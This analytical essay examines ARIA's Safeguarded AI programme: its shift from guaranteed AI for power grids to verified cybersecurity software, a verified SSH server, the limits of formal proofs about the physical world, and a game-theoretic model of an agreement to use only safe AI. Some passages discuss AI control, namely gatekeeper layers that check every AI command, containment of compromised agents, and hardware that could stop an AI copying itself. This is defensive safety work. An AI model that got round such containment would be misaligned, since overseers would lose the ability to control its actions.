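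Dalrymple had already given two practical reasons for preferring software. He expected AI to change society sooner than he once had, so the programme needed results sooner, and experiments in information technology give results faster than those in other fields. An engineer can attack a verified firewall on the day it is finished, while a grid operator might want months of trials before putting a new controller into use.

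These reasons explain why ARIA preferred cybersecurity, but progress in AI also strengthened the case for the phase it cancelled. The second-phase teams were going to rely on AI to write models and proofs, and AI had become better at both. ARIA also had the money, since its new cybersecurity call offered £20m, more than twice the cancelled phase's budget. It judged that the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

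ARIA reached this judgement before all the results were in. It had originally planned to choose second-phase projects in early 2026, based on what the pilots had produced. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page gives the project's end date as 26 May 2026, well after the announcement. In explaining its decision, ARIA cited neither a lack of interest from operators nor the pilots' findings. The cancellation is only weak evidence that operators lacked interest. An eager grid operator might have made cancelling harder, but ARIA had just cancelled its machine-learning track despite already having applicants for it.

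ARIA also said it was considering extensions for a few pilots that had made exceptional progress. The call limited pilots to 15 months, and SAGEflex, which started in February 2025, ran for the full 15. SAILS has probably received an extension, because in late June 2026 ARIA was still asking HASH about its plans for ARIA-funded supply-chain work over the following year. HASH also leads the programme's research on how people interact with AI, so some of the money may come from that part of the programme.

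### What one live deployment would have settled

ARIA's test has therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the sceptical claim about the economy. If the second phase had gone ahead and succeeded, one operator using the product live would have refuted the claim that "no one" would use guaranteed AI. But ARIA would have spent several million pounds developing that product, and the result would not have shown whether the operator would have paid that much itself or renewed the contract once the grant ended.

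ARIA also chose an odd comparison, asking its teams to beat existing operations when the claim is that companies will prefer mainstream AI. A system can beat existing operations and still lose to mainstream AI. Suppose guaranteed AI would save a grid operator £10m a year, while mainstream AI would save £12m because it can take actions that nobody can prove safe, but might cause a blackout costing £1 billion. The guarantee is worth having only if the operator puts the chance of such a blackout above 0.2% a year. If the operator would bear only a tenth of the blackout's cost, with households and businesses bearing the rest, the threshold rises to 2%.

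ARIA could reply that it chose fields where mainstream AI was too unreliable to compete. That was reasonable in 2024, but it becomes less so as models become more reliable, and ARIA itself changed course because of the speed of AI progress.

A better reply is that the operator has no good way of knowing how reliable mainstream AI is. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the annual chance of a blackout is below 0.2%, it would need about 1,500 years of operation without one. Simulation could supply those years quickly, but only if the simulated grid behaved like the real one, and building and auditing such a model is most of the work a gatekeeper requires. An operator that has done this may find that the proof takes fairly little extra work. This argument would apply mainly to rare disasters. For frequent, minor errors, such as a late delivery, the operator could learn what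 it needed to know from a few months of ordinary trials.

The pilots offer only hints about which operators think this way. Morstyn and Vilkinsons both report that unreliability is holding AI back in their industries, but both are also developing solutions to it. The interviews with supply-chain staff are more independent and could still show which mistakes companies fear most and what they do about them now. The interviews cannot show how much a company would pay, because people tend to overstate what they would pay when they don't have to spend the money.

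Ammann has kept open the option of returning to power grids, supply chains and medical devices as the programme's tools improve, and has raised the possibility of another call for applications in 2027, but the programme ends that December. A team starting from scratch in 2027 would have less time than the pilots had, so any system an operator has in live use by 2028 would most likely have to come from work already under way, such as HASH's.

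## ARIA's move to verified cybersecurity software in 2026

After cancelling the second phase for power grids and supply chains, ARIA redirected the applied track to software. Its call of 20 May 2026 offered £20m for security software with machine-checked proofs of its most important properties. ARIA planned to fund three to six blue teams at £2.5m to £3.5m each, and one red team at £2m to £3m.

The work runs from 1 September 2026 to the end of November 2027, in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, and then the red team attacks it for a week. In the last week, the blue team studies the red team's report and agrees its next target with ARIA. The period lasts 65 weeks, and ARIA keeps some of it for workshops and reporting, so a team that starts on time can fit in about seven cycles.

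In the call, Ammann argues that defenders can win this contest. An attacker on a network can only send data to a program and hope it does something unintended. If engineers specify everything the program may do and prove that it never does anything else, the attacker has nothing to exploit. She limits the claim to what she calls "pure cyber", which excludes phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels.

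ARIA puts the worldwide damage from cyberattacks at several trillion pounds a year and estimates that 30–40% of it comes from attacks made purely through code. It concludes that a robust defence would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year to the public. That figure is generous, because attackers who could no longer break in through code would put more effort into phishing. It is also a benefit to society as a whole, and a company selling a verified component might collect very little of it.

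### The call compared with HACMS

ARIA cites HACMS as a precedent, but it has set up a different kind of programme.

| | HACMS | ARIA's 2026 call |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $106m | £20m |
| What teams verify | Critical software in whole vehicles | Single components, such as a login server or a proof checker |
| Who attacks | Professional testers with the source code | One independent contractor with the source code and AI tools |
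| Time for each attack | Six weeks | One week |
| Length of a cycle | 18 months | Eight weeks |
| Intended users | Military contractors, then civilian manufacturers | Infrastructure operators and anyone running widely used software |
| Who finds the proofs | Specialists with automatic solvers | Mainly AI, supervised by two to four people |

The HACMS team took 16 months to produce its first hardened quadcopter, longer than an ARIA blue team has in total. ARIA chose short cycles because it does not know what AI will be able to prove a year ahead. Its 2024 plan was out of date within two years, and a team that picks a new target every eight weeks can choose harder ones as the models improve.

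Ammann warns that proposals are unlikely to succeed unless AI is central to them, and expects teams to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over seven cycles that is up to £1.4m, or between 40% and 56% of a team's grant. The programme could produce a rough price for a verified component, which HACMS never did. A £3m grant spread over seven cycles is about £430,000 per target, including wages. But ARIA requires teams to publish only their specifications and proofs, not their costs.

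One week is a short time for an attack, though the red team can watch the blue teams' work during the six weeks of building. ARIA also wants it to concentrate on weaknesses that can remain after proof, including mistakes in integrating the component into a larger system. But if a team moves to an unrelated target each time, each component faces only one week of attack, whereas the HACMS aircraft went through several rounds.

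The HACMS attackers also broke into the original aircraft first, which gave the later results a baseline. ARIA asks its red team to attack only the blue teams' systems. For a well-known kind of software, the public record of flaws in existing versions could serve as a rough baseline instead.

HACMS had a clear advantage in finding users because Boeing owned the helicopter and its engineers did the rebuilding. An ARIA team may consist entirely of researchers. ARIA offers to introduce teams to infrastructure operators it knows, who can correct an unrealistic specification and might later install the result. However, operators do not have to join a team or commit to anything.

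### Whether the terms find buyers

ARIA takes adoption more seriously than most research funders do. Ammann describes adoption by such operators as the programme's ultimate test of success, and ARIA rejects projects with no plausible path to deployment. It will help teams find users, investors and partners, and may give extra money to a team whose product is ready to scale up. Teams may sell their product, give its code away or have it merged into existing free software.

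The call also resembles the open Air Force competitions that Howell and colleagues found more successful than conventional ones. Teams propose their own targets, so a company can adapt a product it already hopes to sell. But ARIA has to approve each target, which could lead the company to favour what interests ARIA over what its customers want.

But these terms test a team's adoption plan, which takes little effort to write. ARIA pays all of a project's costs, so applicants do not need other funding, though ARIA will count it in their favour where it strengthens the project. If ARIA had required each team to find a bank or water company willing to pay even £300,000 towards a £3m project, that money would have been better evidence of demand than any adoption plan. The requirement would also have excluded teams working on widely needed components that no single customer will pay for, which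 may be why ARIA did not impose it.

Teams own the software they build. If a team has taken no steps towards selling or deploying it within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the code on open terms. This helps when the team is the obstacle, for instance because its members have returned to university research and don't respond to manufacturers, but not when manufacturers aren't interested. A few meetings with possible customers would probably count as taking steps. For a project that runs to the end of November 2027, the 12 months end almost a year after the programme is due to close, so ARIA will have to keep checking after the programme's staff have moved on.

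The duty to publish specifications and proofs has a stronger effect, which could help or hinder sales. Buyers cannot see how secure a product is, but publication makes it easier to judge because an expert they choose can inspect the claims. The red team's reports could also help, because ARIA wants them to be clear enough to serve as an external record of how each system performed.

ARIA is asking teams to publish their specifications, which are often the hardest part to produce now that AI can write the proofs. A competitor could have AI agents write a different program that meets a published specification, and sell that. Keeping the program secret is also awkward, because in tools such as Dafny and Verus the proof sits inside the source code, and nobody can check a proof without having the program, at least in compiled form.

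Ammann says one of the programme's unanswered questions is how verified systems can reach customers without weakening the assurance that makes them valuable. The seL4 products that run outside the kernel's proofs show how easily that assurance can be weakened.

In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann compares the task to the repair of the millennium bug, when thousands of teams fixed old software before the year 2000. Companies paid for much of that work themselves, which is an encouraging precedent for demand, but they knew the date on which their systems might fail. Ammann acknowledges that AI-enabled attacks have no such date. A finance director can therefore put off paying for protection against an attack that may never come.

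### A verified SSH server

One of ARIA's six example targets is Secure Shell (SSH), the protocol administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The two computers first agree on encryption, then the user proves who they are, and only after that can they run commands. Most servers handle these requests with OpenSSH, a free program.

Anyone on the internet can send data to an SSH server, so a flaw in the steps before login can be disastrous. In 2024 security researchers found one in OpenSSH, nicknamed regreSSHion, that could let an attacker take complete control of a machine without logging in. OpenSSH limits how long a user has to log in. When the time ran out, an alarm interrupted the program at whatever point it had reached and ran code that was not safe to run there. An attacker could exploit this by timing the interruption well.

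ARIA suggests three levels of ambition. At the lowest, a team would verify the code that reads incoming messages, sets up encryption and authenticates users. The next level would add the code that handles several channels over one connection. The highest would be a complete server that administrators could install in place of their current one.

Call a run r a particular sequence of incoming data together with a particular timing of alarms and other events. The central security property is then that, for every run r and every user u,

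session opens for u in r ⇒ u authenticated correctly in r ∧ u is authorised

Because the statement covers every possible timing as well as every input, proving it would rule out a bug like regreSSHion that let in an unauthorised user. The team would also prove that no input can corrupt the program's memory.

A server that refused every connection would satisfy this property. It would also satisfy the opening line of ARIA's sketch of the specification, under which the server must either process an input as the SSH standards prescribe or reject it. The team would have to add a requirement in the other direction:

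u is authorised ∧ u follows the protocol in r ⇒ session opens for u in r

Even this needs exceptions, such as when a user takes too long or a server runs out of memory. Someone has to decide on each exception, and an attacker may be able to exploit a careless one. A contact who runs real servers would be most valuable for this kind of work.

The trusted computing base would still be large. ARIA lets the team assume that the cryptographic code is correct, which is reasonable because verified cryptographic libraries exist. It also lets the team trust the operating system. On most servers that is Linux, where Claude Mythos Preview found several flaws that let an ordinary user take complete control. A verified SSH server would keep strangers out of such a machine, but a student with a legitimate account could still take it over. If the proof is about source code, the team must also trust the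 compiler.

An attacker with a stolen key would count as an authorised user, just as on the HACMS aircraft. Compromised suppliers also fall outside the threat model. In 2024 someone who had spent years gaining the trust of a small compression project's maintainers hid a back door in its code. The SSH server on some versions of Linux loaded that code, so a proof about the SSH program alone would not have covered the back door.

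Who would adopt the software depends on how much of it the team finishes. Administrators cannot install a verified login step alone, so OpenSSH's developers would have to merge it into their program and maintain code whose proof they may not know how to repair. A complete replacement would avoid this, but it would have to support the old equipment and unusual settings that administrators rely on. Linux distributors could then offer it as an option, and cloud companies could run it on their own machines.

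Few of these users would pay for the software itself, because they pay nothing for OpenSSH. Suppose a cloud company faces an emergency like regreSSHion once every four years, costing £4m in staff time and interruptions. Preventing it would be worth £1m a year, enough to employ several engineers to maintain the verified server. But the company would have much less reason to fund the original £3m project, because its competitors would probably get the same protection free. Administrators are unlikely to trust a closed SSH server, so the code would probably be open.

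A manufacturer of gateways for remote access to factory equipment looks like a better customer. It already charges for its product, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires it to supply free security updates for years. It could use the verified server to reduce the number of patches, and could pay the blue team for integration and support. ARIA says it is particularly interested in such components, which can protect old industrial systems without a redesign. But the manufacturer would be paying mainly for fewer emergencies, and might decide not to pay if AI scanning made OpenSSH almost as reliable.

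### Whether ARIA gave up the harder test

In 2026, ARIA is funding the kind of verified software work that it left out of the applied track in 2024 on the grounds that it would not change AI researchers' minds. That reason followed from the agency's general conditions for a programme, which Ammann repeats in the revised thesis. A programme should change what people think is possible or valuable, be able to bring large social and economic returns, and be unlikely to succeed without ARIA.

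The case against the change is that verified software cannot show whether anyone would use AI that acts in the world under a mathematical guarantee, which is the question ARIA started with. An AI that writes a verified SSH server finishes its job before the server is switched on, so the customer never has to trust the AI, or to choose between a guaranteed AI and a more capable one without a guarantee. Switching to software also avoids the hardest part of the original plan, modelling something like a street's electricity use.

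ARIA's reason for dropping the machine-learning track can also be used to argue against the new call. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he expected many of the capabilities the track would have developed to "come online soon by default", and the same may be true of verified software. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published large proofs about open-source libraries and Signal's code without ARIA funding, which makes it harder to argue that such work needs a public agency.

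ARIA's defenders can reply that the doubts have changed since HACMS. That programme showed that a large team of specialists could secure a helicopter, but not whether a handful of people with AI could, in weeks, secure the ordinary software that hospitals and banks depend on. In her letter, Ammann accepts that formal methods work in principle but says they have never become standard in industry. Defenders can add that an AI company demonstrating its model may stop when the proof is complete, while ARIA's teams have to face attackers and look for users.

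The 2026 attacks and discoveries also support the change, because they made weak software a more pressing danger than it had been in 2024. A useful component can spread quickly, since a single change to a popular program can reach millions of machines, whereas each grid operator has to be persuaded separately to adopt a new controller.

Some of the original idea also survives in ARIA's list of targets. One target is a layer around an AI system that forces every message, command or request to pass through a fixed series of checks before it takes effect. The proof would establish that no output can bypass the checks, but not that the checks are right. In the case of the charging cars, it would guarantee that every instruction reached the program that protects the transformer, but not that the program had the correct figure for the transformer's capacity. Another target is software that restricts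 each AI agent to the files, tools and network connections it has explicit permission to use, even after an attacker has taken control of the agent.

Unlike orders for a verified SSH server, orders for these products would bear on ARIA's original question, because customers would be buying a guarantee about what an AI can do. The change is easy to defend as a response to a growing threat, but most of what the new teams might sell will provide little evidence about demand for guaranteed AI.

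### Eight projects and a second round

ARIA planned for three to six blue teams but is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, according to Ammann's programme page. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The work on containing agents retains part of the gatekeeper idea. The Android work has an obvious way to reach a very large number of users, if Google or the phone makers accept the code.

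Eight blue teams at the advertised minimum of £2.5m would use up the whole £20m, leaving nothing for the red team. If the red team is one of the eight, the total could be as low as £19.5m. Otherwise ARIA must have made smaller awards or found more money. The larger number of teams also means more work for the red team, which ARIA had expected to handle three to five systems in the same week.

ARIA planned to review later applications about once a month, but it has since moved to Ammann's current arrangement of quarterly batches, in which it may fund nobody. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, the second round was for blue teams only. It opened on 4 September 2026 and closed on 31 October, and applicants were due to hear the outcome on 30 November.

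On the original timetable, the first week of attacks fell in mid-October 2026 and the second falls in the week of 8 December. ARIA planned its first wider review after three cycles, which would be around February 2027. Results from the first cycle can show whether a component withstood a week of attack, but it is too early to learn much from them about customers.

Teams from the second round could start in January 2027 and complete at most five cycles. If a third round follows three months later, its teams would have about eight months, less than ARIA's ten-month minimum for a project. Unless ARIA extends the programme or accepts shorter projects, it has probably already chosen the teams that will test its case for verified software.

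## Whether a market for verified software would make safe AI competitive

In 2024, ARIA asked whether anyone would choose AI that comes with a guarantee over more capable AI that does not. Sales of verified software would not settle this on their own, and would help guaranteed AI compete only if the tools, skills and trust behind verified software also made guaranteed AI easier to build and sell.

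### What each guarantee covers

HACMS and Safeguarded AI have used the language of proof for three different products.

| Product | What the proof establishes | What the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Code that people wrote (HACMS) | The code meets its specification | The specification, the hardware and any unverified parts |
| An AI controller with a limit on harm (ARIA, 2024) | In a mathematical model of its surroundings, the controller keeps the chance of harm below a set figure | All of the above, and the model of the physical world |
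| Code that AI wrote (ARIA, 2026) | The code has certain security properties | The same things as for HACMS |

Verified code carries much the same guarantee whether a person or an AI wrote it, because a checker confirms the result either way. Of the products discussed here, only the controller ARIA envisaged in 2024 would carry a guarantee about how an AI behaves in the world.

The difference shows in the mathematics. Part of seL4's isolation guarantee is a property called integrity. In simplified form, it covers every program p, every memory location m, and every step that takes the computer from state s to state s′ on behalf of p:

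p has no permission to write to m ⇒ s′(m) = s(m)

Here s(m) is the contents of m before the step, and s′(m) is its contents afterwards. The statement involves no probabilities and refers to nothing outside the computer.

Dalrymple's original thesis gives this example of a specification for an AI controller:

E_ω∼Ω ( ∃v:V Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

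Ω covers all the ways that unknowns such as the weather and equipment faults could turn out, with their probabilities, and ω is one of them. WorldModel is the mathematical description of the surroundings. It has a slot, S, for whatever is in charge, and the arrow ↦ fills the slot with either the AI controller or a stand-in that does nothing. V is the set of people in the model and v is one of them. Harmed(v) is true if v comes to harm. ∃ means "there is at least one", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". E averages over every ω, counting 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, which gives the probability that the statement is true.

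The AI must have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

This formula still leaves difficult choices open. It treats injury to one person and injury to a million as the same event. It also doesn't specify a time period. If the model covers a single day, the permitted risk over a year could be as high as 3.65%. And if a power grid's controller did nothing, the grid would collapse and hospital patients would be harmed, so the formula would not count harm that an AI controller caused them. A grid operator would have to compare the AI with its present control system instead, and a proof checker would not detect a failure to do so.

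### A verified firewall and an unverified controller

In ARIA's 2025 interview, Dalrymple said his leading idea for demonstrating the programme's tools was a verified firewall for connections across the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once communicated over dedicated wires, but many now use the internet.

Suppose a grid operator installs these firewalls between its control room and its substations, and puts an unverified AI in charge of the control room. The main property is that, for every command m,

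a substation accepts m ⇒ the control room sent m

As long as the encryption keys stay secret, an outsider can no longer cut off a town's power by forging a command. But if the AI sends a command to open the wrong circuit breaker, the firewall will let it through, because the command is genuine.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year attackers have a 2% chance of causing a major blackout through the network and the AI has a 3% chance of causing one by mistake. The total risk is about 5%. If the firewall cuts the attackers' chance to 0.2%, the total falls to about 3.2%. Now suppose the operator feels safer and lets the AI run more of the grid, which raises the AI's chance to 5%. The total is then about 5.2%, slightly higher than before the operator bought the firewall.

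The operator could add a rule that the AI may disconnect at most 300 megawatts of customer demand in any ten minutes. Engineers don't need to model the grid to prove that a program enforces this rule, because the program only has to add up commands. The geofence on the HACMS helicopter worked in a similar way. But when a large power station fails, the AI may have to disconnect 500 megawatts within seconds to save the rest of the grid, and the verified limit would prevent that. The operator therefore still needs a physical model of the grid to choose the right limit.

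The firewall also protects the grid equally well whether or not the controller is guaranteed, so it gives the operator no new reason to pay for the guarantee. If anything, it removes one objection to using mainstream AI.

### What would carry over

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue for expecting more. The position paper's 17 authors include Ammann and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory has since brought the figure below 0.4%. They expect narrow products, such as machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, to be valuable soon and to encourage further development, which is close to the idea of a beachhead.

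They also argue that guaranteed AI could get cheaper with use. Developers have to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new AI system, which tempts them to test less thoroughly, but they could reuse a good specification and verification method. Suppose testing costs £5m for each grid controller, while verification costs £30m once for a model and specification, then £1m for each controller. Verification becomes cheaper overall at the eighth controller.

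But a grid changes as people install solar panels and heat pumps. If keeping the model of the grid accurate cost £10m a year and the operator replaced its controller once a year, testing would always be cheaper. Software has an advantage because a processor does not change after the customer buys it.

Proof checkers should carry over well, because a general-purpose checker such as Lean can handle a theorem about probabilities as well as one about a login server. Skill in writing specifications should also carry over. In the revised thesis, Ammann expects this skill to matter more as AI takes over the search for proofs, because people will have to put most of their trust in the specifications and assumptions.

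That skill has a limit, which a commenter on the online forum LessWrong explained with an example. An engineer can prove that no attacker will break a program, which is the kind of proof a firewall needs. An AI controller needs a proof that it will never break anything else, which is much harder because the proof needs a description of everything the controller might affect. A harmless-looking series of requests might set off an unknown bug in an old database on the other side of the world.

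Red teams would face a similar difficulty. The HACMS attackers had six weeks to try anything they liked on the aircraft's computers, but no grid operator will let a red team black out a city to test the model's predictions. Red teams could still look for conditions that the model leaves out, or test its predictions on a small laboratory grid.

Buyers' trust might carry over too easily. A utility that has used a verified firewall for five years without trouble may assume that a "verified" controller is as dependable. If that controller caused a blackout because its model was wrong, customers might lose confidence in verified software too.

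### The missing model of the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone will soon have a good enough model of the physical world. His example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the onboard software but proved nothing about the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

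Biology is much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that guaranteed AI could screen DNA orders for sequences that might be used to make a pathogen. Dickson replies that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a narrower guarantee, that a synthesiser cannot make certain known pathogens, which would avoid most of this problem.

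Dickson also thinks that supporters promise a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that they do not, since the specification can allow a small probability of harm. The formula in Dalrymple's thesis allows for one.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) offers a more substantial reply, arguing that a model can be cautious instead of exact. It might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. A proof based on such a model holds for every possibility the model allows.

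Caution can make a model useless. Suppose a street of 100 homes has a transformer that can carry 500 kilowatts, and total demand has never passed 200. A very cautious model might allow for each home drawing up to 10 kilowatts, or 1,000 in total. No one could then prove that a controller would keep the transformer safe unless the controller could cut homes off. If the model limits each home to 4 kilowatts, the proof is easy, but homes may exceed that limit on the coldest night of the year. One critic called it "risible" to suppose that anyone could build models that are both cautious enough to be true and precise enough to be useful. That criticism is too strong for a street of houses, where engineers have meters and decades of records, but it is serious for anything that depends on human psychology.

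Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the model add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proven guarantee holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee can only be shown to hold for the whole year with a probability of 90%. To keep the added risk over the year below one in 10,000, ε would have to be about one in a billion, and an operator would struggle to show from data that its model was that good. Ammann's answer relies on the gatekeeper's monitor and backup controller. The proof then only has to show that the backup could still take over within the next few steps, which is much easier.

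Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper, also replied that engineers should design systems so that they can be verified, starting with infrastructure, including the hardware that AI runs on. Verified hardware could limit how much computing power an AI uses or stop it from copying itself, and proving that these limits hold would not require a model of a power grid or a human body. This is the most direct route from verified software to safer AI. But an AI could still do harm through the actions it was allowed to take, and the limits would not apply to AI running on other hardware.

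Progress is most likely where engineers control the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have already written adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers. Ammann's thesis outlines a plan for a similar progression, from ordinary software to software verified together with its hardware, then to embedded devices and physical systems. Each step would require a model that covers a little more of the world. A company that sold verified firewalls would be well placed to take the next step, but would still be far from selling a controller for a national grid.

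### ARIA's case for an agreement

Even if all this worked, guaranteed AI might do too little to compete. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but thinks that doing so instead of building generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

Dalrymple answered this objection by arguing that guaranteed AI did not have to earn as much as unconstrained AI, because states and companies might agree to use only guaranteed AI for a limited time. They would use it to build defences against rogue AI, after which unconstrained AI would be safe to use. He thought they could agree to this if they expected the wait to last less than 15 years and guaranteed AI to deliver more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value in the meantime.

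An appendix to his thesis models this as a game between two players, each of whom chooses safe or mainstream AI. A player scores 1 for winning the race with mainstream AI that stays under control, 0.1 for losing to such a rival, and 0 if there is an accident. Mainstream AI has a 50% chance of an accident, and safe AI 0.6%. If only one player chooses safe AI, that player has a 5% chance of winning. A player who loses to safe AI still gets at least 99% of what the winner gets, because the winner would share the benefits.

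The value of safe AI, before allowing for accidents, is

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

T is the wait in years, and α₀ is the share of unconstrained AI's value that safe AI delivers during the wait. γ is 1/1.0533, which makes a benefit a year from now worth about 5% less than the same benefit today. Dalrymple estimated a ten-year wait and a share of 16.9% for a successful programme. That gives α = 0.66, of which 0.59 comes from the years after the wait.

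If both players keep to the agreement, each scores about 0.66. A player who breaks it while the other keeps it has a 95% chance of winning the race and then a 50% chance of avoiding an accident. Together these chances contribute 0.475 to the player's score, and the small chance of losing to safe AI raises it to 0.51. The first row of the table gives Dalrymple's own results, and the others follow from his formulas.

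| Wait, and share of value during it | Both keep the agreement | Breaking it alone | Keeping it alone | Both break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years, 16.9% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 20 years, 16.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 13 years, 6% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 30 years, 3% | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

With a ten-year wait, neither player gains by breaking the agreement first. If the wait were 20 years and nothing else changed, each player would score 0.50 by breaking the agreement and 0.46 by keeping it, even though both would do better if they both kept it than if they both broke it.

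According to a later text of the thesis, people in 2024 expected something like the last row, where both players prefer to race. A successful programme would persuade them to expect 13 years and 6%, just enough for an agreement to hold.

The formulas also show that, in this model, the 5% matters much less than how long the wait lasts. If safe AI delivered nothing during the wait, an agreement would still hold for waits of up to about 13 years. A share of 5% extends that limit to about 14 years, and a share of 16.9% extends it to about 17. A thriving market for guaranteed AI would therefore extend the wait the players would tolerate by only a few years.

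Verified software could supply some of that share, since an AI that only writes code for a proof checker works under a guarantee. If unconstrained AI were worth £20 trillion a year, 5% would be £1 trillion, about what ARIA thinks a robust cyber defence would be worth to the public. But the players in the model care about their own gains, and most of that benefit would go to others. Whether 5% is realistic depends largely on what share of economically valuable work people could formally verify, a question raised by a commenter on Ammann's essay.

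The assumed chance of an accident matters more than any market. Dalrymple chose 50% because he regarded it as the least confident estimate. If the players think the chance is below about 34%, each does better by breaking the agreement, even with a ten-year wait. At 10%, a player who breaks it alone scores 0.89. Such an agreement would therefore need governments and companies to believe that mainstream AI is extremely dangerous, and sales of verified firewalls would not persuade them.

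### Why ARIA now expects less from agreement

Because Ammann thinks timely international agreement has become less likely, ARIA now aims to make society more resilient instead. Her revised thesis does not give detailed reasons, but Dalrymple's model may help explain why faster progress in AI would make agreement less likely. Developers are already selling mainstream AI, so the players begin in the last column of the table. A player who switches to safe AI alone goes from 0.28 to 0.08. With a ten-year wait, switching makes sense only if a player is at least 57% sure the other will too. With 13 years and 6%, the figure is 87%. Rivals would need time to build that much confidence in each other, and faster progress would leave them less time.

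They would also need to check on each other. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that proofs would help, much as inspections helped make nuclear treaties possible, because parties who distrust each other can run the same checker. Dickson objects that a proof does not show which system a company is running. A company could give inspectors a valid proof about one AI and use another. Ammann's thesis lists this among the problems still to solve. Buyers of a verified firewall have a much easier task because they can install the program themselves.

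Resilience makes sense as a goal if the players won't reach an agreement. Suppose verified software and other defences cut the chance of an accident with mainstream AI from 50% to 30%. When both players race, each then scores 0.39 instead of 0.28. But a player who broke an agreement while the other kept it would now score 0.70, more than the 0.66 for keeping it, because the defences make mainstream AI safer and so more attractive.

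The same defences could also shorten the wait, because the purpose of waiting is to build them. If the wait fell from ten years to eight, keeping the agreement would again be the better choice, though only just. Sales of verified software could therefore make an agreement on safe AI either harder or easier to reach, depending largely on whether governments used the added security to end the dangerous period sooner or to deploy mainstream AI more widely.
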